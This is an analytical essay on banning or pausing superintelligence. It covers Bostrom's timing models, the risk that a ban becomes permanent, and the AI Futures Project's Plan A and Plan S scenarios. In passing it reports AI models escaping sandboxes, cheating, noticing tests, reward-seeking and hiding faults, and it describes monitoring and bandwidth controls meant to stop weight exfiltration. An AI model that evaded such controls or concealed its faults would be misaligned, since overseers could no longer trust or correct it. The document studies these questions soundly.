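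Many people think that friendship, work, children and old age are worth having for their own sake, whether or not anyone ever settles another galaxy. Some would prefer to keep the human condition much as it is, including ageing and death, for ten thousand years or more. For them, a superintelligence that changed human nature would destroy something valuable even if everyone enjoyed the result.

A great future may also not require superintelligence. Modern science is only about 400 years old, and NASA has already changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Given another 100,000 years, people could probably learn to deflect large asteroids, and might build fusion reactors and settle other planets. Coordinating projects across several star systems may be beyond unassisted humans, as those who fear stagnation argue, but the AI that most bans permit would help people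 considerably.

The assumption that the ban never ends may be the weakest. Barnett argued that a ban would need more and more control as computing became cheaper. If he is right, a ban will probably fail long before it has deprived humanity of most of its future, although a sudden failure could create its own dangers. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed treaty has no end date, seem to want superintelligence eventually. They hope that people made much more intelligent through genetic engineering could guide the world safely towards it.

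### Why a long delay may cost little

Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives, even if only biological humans lived there. If people could run human minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. These losses seem to be an overwhelming reason to develop technology as fast as possible.

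Bostrom argued for the opposite priority, that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically delay technology by years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years and is equally valuable throughout, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value, while extinction would lose all of it. Such a delay is therefore worth accepting if it cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A hundred-year ban would lose only one ten-millionth of the future's value, so it would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point.

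This result strongly supports a temporary ban but counts against a permanent one, which would forfeit nearly all of that future, just as extinction would. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning should care little whether a ban lasts 20 years or 200, but a great deal whether anyone will ever be able to lift it.

The reasoning also assumes that the total number of good lives is what matters. On a person-affecting view, nobody suffers a loss by never being born. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut existing people's lives short by an average of about 40 years. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that someone with this view would have to balance safety against speed, because people now alive might live to benefit from advanced technology only if it came soon.

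### The best time to launch, for people now alive

More than twenty years later, Bostrom worked out that balance in detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, the choice is between launching now and never launching.

- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left to live.
- After a successful launch, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400, so the average person has 1,400 years left.
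- A failed launch kills everyone at once. The chance of failure is x.

Launching gives people more expected years of life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A second model allows people to wait while safety research continues. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and p₀ the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today. Safety research reduces that chance at a steady rate r. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

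E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Expected life is longest if people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and P* is 0.0243 / 0.130, or about 19%. With a starting risk of 20%, waiting a year removes about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. That loss is also about two percentage points, so the best wait is only eight months.

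| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if it starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow research favors an early launch at most of these starting risks, because people would die of other causes before the research made much difference. Fast research also keeps the wait short, because it soon removes most of the risk. Even if the starting risk is 99% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the justified wait is only about 16 years.

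The average obscures a conflict between people with different life expectancies. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, then by the same formula someone with six years left should accept a 61% risk of catastrophe. Someone with 75 years left should wait until the risk falls to 11%, which would take six years from a starting risk of 20%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

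Other refinements change the best launch date but not the general picture. With a starting risk of 50% and the same rate of research, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if extra years also become somewhat less valuable as a life gets longer.

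Bostrom also thinks a pause would be most useful just after AGI becomes available, when he expects safety research to go fastest because researchers could study the system they need to make safe. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the best pause after it arrives lasts nine months if the risk starts at 20% and 16 months if it starts at 50%. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on AGI would stop development before this period of faster safety research. Bostrom chose the model's rates of progress to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. Safety research may not speed up if the first AGI is too dangerous to study safely.

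Better medicine would make the best time to build superintelligence much later. If people expected deaths from ageing to fall by 90% within five years, without AGI, their risk of dying during a 50-year wait would be about the same as their risk over less than ten years today. A ban that let medical AI keep improving might therefore reduce the number of people who die during the delay it causes.

### Objections to the model

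In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, rejects the person-affecting premise. He argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Bostrom replies that he thinks the premise is worth considering alongside others but doesn't endorse it as a complete view. He adds that governments spend far more on the living than on people who might exist in future millennia. Habryka answers that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends, and most voters and politicians would surely mind.

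Jan Kulveit objects that Bostrom's model counts years of life and how good they are, but leaves out much of what people want, including happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and, for some, a world they can understand. Bostrom does discuss love for children and grandchildren, which favours waiting, but he thinks people's love for their parents roughly cancels it out. He leaves the wish for humanity to continue for a separate analysis.

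In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom's comparison to surgery strengthens this objection, because surgeons normally ask the patient. Some people would refuse this operation, and a failed operation would kill them along with everyone who had agreed to it.

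The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One reader pointed out that the people who control a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If a failed launch could lead to something worse than death, the acceptable risk would be lower, perhaps much lower.

The choice of premise matters more than any of the refinements. An earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), compares the risk from launching AGI with the risk that something else will destroy civilisation first. Suppose the AI risk starts at 20%, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and other dangers amount to Ord's 9% a century until a successful launch removes them. Humanity then has the best chance of survival if it waits about 30 years, until the AI risk is below 1%. With the same starting risk and research, Bostrom's model for people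 now alive gives a best wait of eight months.

### When to accept a chance of permanence

A ban that makes superintelligence safer might also turn out to be permanent. Bostrom thinks this is a particular danger with an international prohibition, because development could not continue anywhere else. Even leaders who intend to launch superintelligence might keep postponing it.

A break-even calculation shows how large a chance of permanence is worth accepting. Suppose that without a ban there is a 20% chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe worth nothing, and an 80% chance of the best outcome, worth 1. A ban that eventually ends cuts the chance of catastrophe to 5%. But there is a chance q that the ban never ends, in which case the future is worth v. The ban is worthwhile if:

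(1 − q) × 0.95 + q × v > 0.80

This is the same as q < 0.15 / (0.95 − v). If the permanently banned world is worth nothing, q must be below about 16%. If it is worth half as much as the best outcome, q must be below about 33%. The table gives the limit on q for other levels of risk, still assuming that a ban that ends cuts the risk to 5%.

| Risk without a ban | Permanent ban worth nothing | Worth a quarter of the best outcome | Worth half |
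|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| 20% | 16% | 21% | 33% |
| 50% | 47% | 64% | 100% |
| 90% | 89% | No limit | No limit |

People may therefore disagree about a ban because they disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, how likely a ban is to become permanent, or how good life would be if it did (v). Someone who counts every possible life in the supercluster will put v close to zero. Someone who thinks ordinary human life is nearly as good as anything that could replace it might put v at 0.9, and would support the ban at a 20% risk even if it were certain to last forever.

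The American bill comes close to that last case because its prohibition has no exit condition, though Congress could still repeal it. If q were 1, the bill would be worthwhile only if the world it preserved were worth more than 80% of the best outcome, or more than 10% for someone who put the risk at 90%.

These limits are probably too high, because they assume that nothing is lost during a ban. If other dangers stayed at Ord's 9% a century and the ban lasted 50 years, the chance of reaching the best outcome afterwards would fall from 95% to about 91%. At a 20% risk, the limits on q would fall from 16% to 12%, and from 33% to 26%.

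A ban could also end by collapsing. Suppose three in ten of the bans that end collapse into a sudden race, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, while the rest end carefully, with a 5% chance. Ignoring the other dangers, the average chance of success after a ban is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.875. The limit on q falls to about 9% if a permanent ban is worth nothing, and to 20% if it is worth half the best outcome. Making a ban harder to abandon might prevent some of those collapses, but it would also raise the chance that nobody ever lifts it.

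## Scenarios of a world that halts or slows AI

A written scenario of a ban on superintelligence has to specify who would enforce it, what researchers would do while it lasted and how it would end. Calculations about the best time to launch superintelligence leave these details out. The most thorough scenario so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

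The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its *AI 2040*, which announces the new scenario, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen as wanting the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

### What a scenario can test

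Writing a plan out in full can reveal contradictions that could go unnoticed in a short policy paper. The group calls this "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group says it often wrote up an idea it liked, found that the idea contradicted another part of the plan, and had to choose between them.

A scenario can be consistent and still far-fetched, so it cannot show how likely its events are. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if such a plan is adopted. Together these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. These estimates are judgements, and a reader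 could accept the whole scenario while disagreeing with them.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that so much detail creates "a false sense of coherence" and that the scenario mixes forecasts with recommendations. The group accepts that it blurred the two. In the scenario, the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests. Plan A therefore tests whether good American decisions would be enough, but gives little evidence about whether Americans would make them.

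### Plan A, year by year

The dates below come from 80,000 Hours, Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, in which Scott Alexander introduces a scenario he helped write.

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to slow AI down |
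| 2030 | The inspection system is ready; without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived this year |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI's abilities at the same pace |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85% in a year, and Americans start to receive a dividend of $25,000 a year |
| Mid-2030s | AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and both countries hold it there |
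| 2036–37 | About 8% of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | AI takes charge of the most dangerous powers of government, and superintelligence follows |

Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as fundamentally an arms control deal. It has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat, so the two governments begin by finding the chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors can trace most of the rest through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that they could locate 98.5% of the chips. The governments then move these chips to licensed sites, where each side can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

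AI companies also have to publish their research, including their training methods and the values they try to give their models. Customers' conversations and the weights of the finished models stay private. Kokotajlo expects publishing the research to help outsiders spot dangerous practices and help companies in other countries catch up, so that no single firm or government controls the best AI.

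The MIRI draft takes nearly the opposite approach, restricting research and keeping tests of new models secret by default. One critic of Plan A fears that somebody will publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project replies that companies have less reason to look for better algorithms if they must give them away. But according to a reader in the project's online discussion, Romeo Dean, a team member, has since accepted that regulators would have to bring about most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

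Finally, the plan aims to make progress reversible, so that if the deal collapsed, it would not start a race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Each government would be able to disable or destroy the other's new data centres. Each might hold a switch that disables them, or the United States might build its centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

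*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that if China thinks an American project is unsafe and the Americans disagree, the plan has no procedure for settling the dispute before somebody turns the system on. The essay asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A detailed scenario helps people find faults like this one, and a revised plan could add a panel of judges or a compulsory delay.

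A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that the story also lacks a branch in which the American government takes over the AI companies. A candidate might well promise to do that in an election dominated by AI.

### Life in the 2030s

Countries in the scenario limit growth to one doubling of the economy a year by capping computing power and trading permits for it. World output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, which is below the cap. The limit is meant to keep the peace. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years.

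The citizens' dividend fits less well. Alexander says it reaches $1.6 million a person in 2035, while Krier says $1 million. Paying $1.6 million to each of 340 million Americans would cost $544 trillion. If the American economy were worth $40 trillion at the start of 2032 and doubled in each of the next four years, it would reach $640 trillion, and the dividend would take 85% of it. At $1 million a person, it would take 53%. The comparison is rough because the scenario ties the dividend to computing power and adjusts its dollar figures for steep falls in prices. Still, the larger dividend would leave very little for building the data centres and robots that are supposed to produce the growth.

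Krier also thinks the economic model moves much too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal and at work everywhere. Mowshowitz finds the growth forecasts optimistic but thinks the plan would survive slower growth. That seems right for the deal itself, because although the dividend would be smaller, fewer people would have lost their jobs.

Kokotajlo imagines people living in new apartment buildings that robots built, with their material needs more than met. He is much less sure about the rest, but he expects the political parties of the 2020s to break up and new ideologies to replace old ones, some based on ideas that AI discovered. People would still think at their usual speed, which would slow social change somewhat, but they would be talking to assistants that think a hundred times faster.

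### Would that world have avoided value loss?

By 2037 in the main story, humanity has survived, nobody has taken over the world, and power over AI is spread among several countries and companies. That is far better than either ending of *AI 2027*. But Kokotajlo himself compares his 15% to a round of Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six chance of death. His only defense of the plan is that he knows of nothing safer.

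The other main worry is disempowerment. About 60% of American adults have a job today, and under Plan A about seven in eight of those jobs would disappear. Most people would live on government payments and could no longer bargain by refusing to work. The plan offers them some protection, because rival companies would sell similar AI systems and the public could inspect the values built into each one. But people would need fair elections to act on what they learned.

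In 2040, governments also give up some control on purpose. Once they are very certain that AI is aligned, they hand it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes the nuclear weapons. Presidents still decide ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for a leader attempting a coup. This would remove a danger people have lived with since the 1940s if the AI were aligned, but if it were not, governments would have given nuclear weapons to a misaligned AI. Alexander says that superintelligence follows so soon after the handover mainly for the sake of the story, and that if the AI systems needed until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time.

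The last part of the scenario is about dividing up the galaxies. The governments agree to forbid torture and slavery in space, and rely on superintelligence to work out what those words should cover. A reader objected that the scenario seems to assume that intelligence automatically brings good philosophical judgement. An author agreed that this was "a big concern" and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. A mistake at that stage could destroy most of the future's value even if the treaty had held, nobody had seized power and the AI had done what people asked.

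In Plan A, people in 2037 could still lose their future, and anyone who values work and self-government would say they have already lost a lot.

### Plan S, the fuller shutdown

The scenario also sketches four other plans. Under Plan B the United States sabotages its rivals, under Plan C it uses a short lead for safety work, and under Plan D it races. Plan S, short for "Shut It All Down", is the closest of the five to a ban.

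| | Plan A | Plan S | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest new AI allowed | Equal to the best human experts by the mid-2030s | None | Whatever 10^24 operations can train |
| Research on stronger AI | Published, with the most dangerous methods banned | Stops | Banned |
| Computing power | Grows under inspection | Some supporters would dismantle the chip factories | Existing chips stay in use under inspection |
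| End | 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved | No date | When alignment research and controls are good enough, perhaps after decades |

Plan S has no stated duration. One author explains in the online discussion that he gave the alternatives less detail and left this one without a definite outcome. He talks of a world that might be ready to build superintelligence "in a few decades". Some of the plan's supporters want more than 25 years.

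Mowshowitz reports that the group is sympathetic to Plan S but expects it to be unstable and hard to win support for. Plan A offers voters and companies better AI and a larger dividend every year, whereas under Plan S they would go without. The group doesn't rule out Plan S, though, and one author wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A".

### What the time would be for

A halt makes superintelligence safer only if something improves before the halt ends. Supporters of a ban therefore need to explain what would improve, who would do the work and how anyone would know the work had succeeded.

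Alignment research is the obvious use of the time gained. The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok asks what anyone could have worked out about making Claude Mythos safe if the world had paused AI in 2023. GPT-4 was a poor agent, so nobody could have used it to study how capable agents escape sandboxes. The long reinforcement learning runs in which o3 became more reward-seeking also came later.

But researchers often learn from models far behind the frontier. In 2023 a team at Anthropic found a way to pick out individual concepts inside a tiny, one-layer language model. The next year it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product. A pause today would also leave researchers with much richer material than a pause in 2023 would have, including models that cheat, notice when they are being tested, and help run experiments. Some researchers are looking for a theory of how minds come to have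 goals, and this work needs hardly any computing power.

Kokotajlo doubts this would be enough. He thinks a decade of work by humans alone probably wouldn't solve alignment, but a billion honest AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed might solve it in a few years. That is his main reason for letting AI reach the level of top experts before pausing.

Because these AI researchers may not be trustworthy at first, Plan A keeps them in guarded data centres, has AI from other companies and countries monitor them, and limits the network connections so tightly that copying a model out would take decades. If a model's file is 10 terabytes, a connection that would take twenty years to copy it can carry only about 16 kilobytes a second, or about 4,000 tokens. That might be enough for a research team, but it would serve only about a hundred customers at a time, so data centres that sold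 AI to the public would need a different safeguard.

Nate Soares of MIRI objects that people working with AI on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. Modern methods may be unable to produce a safe superintelligence at all, and he doubts that people who had come so far would accept that conclusion. Misaligned systems might also hide their faults, as Kokotajlo himself warns, and even a billion researchers would be little help if nobody could tell which of their results to believe.

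Another possible way out is to make people cleverer. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for this, and a supporter in the online discussion compares building superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired. He imagines raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points. The average person would then reach a score that only about one person in 740 reaches today.

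The science is a long way from that. One researcher now calls his article proposing gene editing in adults "very overly optimistic", though he thinks that changing embryos is quite likely to work within a couple of decades. If that took 15 years to develop and the children needed another 25 to grow up and train, the first of them would start work on alignment after 40 years. A ban with a 2% yearly risk of collapse would have about a 45% chance of lasting that long. Editing embryos for birth is also illegal in many countries, so those countries would have to change their laws to allow it.

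It is unclear whether cleverer people would be more careful. A Plan A author points out that AI companies already employ many very clever people, and imagines "superbabies" who race to superintelligence faster than their parents could have. The supporter replies that most enhanced people would want to stop them. The author would put at least as much hope in other improvements, such as reliable lie detectors, ways to monitor computers without invading privacy, and better public debate.

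The researcher Michael Dickens makes a broader case for a pause. He argues that even if somebody solves alignment, superintelligence will raise other problems that could ruin the future. People might mistreat AI systems that can suffer, ignore the interests of animals, fight wars with AI weapons or lock in mistaken moral views. Few researchers work on most of these problems, and they will not finish if superintelligence is only years away. A pause would give researchers more time to work on all of these problems, so it may do more good than funding a little extra research on each.

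This is a strong argument for problems that only superintelligence would create. It is weaker for gradual disempowerment, which could get worse during a pause that left companies free to replace their staff with AI. The extra time also helps only if people use it. If nobody funds research on the welfare of AI systems, a thirty-year pause will produce little more of it than a three-year pause.

A pause could also hinder alignment research and skew incentives. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that alignment research depends on feedback from working systems, and that it had gone badly in the years before researchers had powerful models to study. Companies now make their models obedient partly because customers want obedient products. A company that could not release a new model would have less reason to pay for that work, and a strong reason to pay for research concluding that the pause could end.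 Officials would have a reason to prolong the pause, since the public would blame them if they approved a system that caused a disaster but might never learn who had died because a cure was delayed.

Racing also skews incentives, probably more. The AI Futures Project argues that companies in a race choose the more marketable option even when a safer one exists. Under Plan A, companies would still have customers and new models, so they would keep some commercial incentive to make AI reliable, and regulators would block the most dangerous shortcuts.

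### Slowing down or stopping

Alexander gives four reasons for not going too slowly.

1. Agreements break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
2. A country might hide the 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to find. The group estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.
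3. Training gets cheaper, until a university's computers are enough to build something dangerous.
4. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, add up while people wait.

He concludes that the work should take a decade or two, or at most a few decades. Some supporters of Plan S answer that governments should dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, and their equipment. One of them thinks a country would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry, which would give diplomats time to revive a broken agreement before a race began. He also expects a world that waits a century to be wiser, and points to how much more peaceful and democratic Europe has become since 1926. But the same century included the Second World War and the Holocaust, which makes the example less comforting than he suggests.

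He has a better argument about what governments can control. He imagines an American agency with 200 staff trying to slow algorithmic progress. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data, and academics suspect that its model has quietly become cleverer. By the time officials have investigated, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The agency is also handling complaints about biased chatbots and a floating data centre that harms fish. He doubts that such an agency could slow progress by more than a factor of two, whereas chips and factories are physical objects that inspectors can count and destroy.

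Hidden chips would be more dangerous under Plan S. If legal computing power doubled every year, a secret stock that started at 1.5% of the world's total would shrink to about 0.05% in five years, and the legal projects would stay far ahead. If all legal training stopped, the same chips would do the only advanced training in the world. The supporter of dismantling replies that chips wear out after about five years, that spies would probably discover the secret project, and that governments that had already blown up their own factories would not hesitate to bomb it.

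A rough calculation shows what the choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on. The assumptions are that Plan A takes ten years and Plan S takes forty. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 15% if Plan A is completed, 3% if Plan S is completed, and 50% if either collapses into a race. If the chip factories are gone when the plan collapses, the 50% falls to 30%. The 15% is Kokotajlo's figure, and the others are only illustrative.

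| Yearly risk that the deal collapses | Plan A | Plan S | Plan S without chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 29% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 12% | 8% |

Plan A is safer than a shutdown that leaves the factories standing if the agreement is fragile, but much less safe if the agreement is durable. Dismantling the factories would make the shutdown, Plan S, safer than Plan A in both cases, but it would also make the agreement much harder to sign. Scher and colleagues already list costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their draft, even though it would keep the existing chips. Plan A would face some of the same resistance, since its temporary shutdown at the start would probably cause a stock market crash too.

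The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, treats restraint as one of three abilities the world needs, along with making AI safe and judging how dangerous it is. He defines restraint as the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it, whether that means one company delaying a model or every country stopping. The three abilities depend on one another. Good safety research reduces the need for restraint, and governments that can't measure the danger won't know when restraint is needed.

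Carlsmith also describes a possible "sweet spot", in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet capable enough to overpower people. If it exists, the best use of restraint is to stay there for as long as possible, which is what Plan A tries to do in the mid-2030s. The danger is overshooting, because nobody knows how wide the sweet spot is. A government could use tests to look for its edge, but models can often recognise when they are being tested.

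Soares thinks Plan A would probably fail as written but still sees a use for it. World leaders might switch to Plan S if inspectors and researchers found alarming evidence along the way. By then the two governments would already know where nearly all the chips were and be able to turn many of them off.
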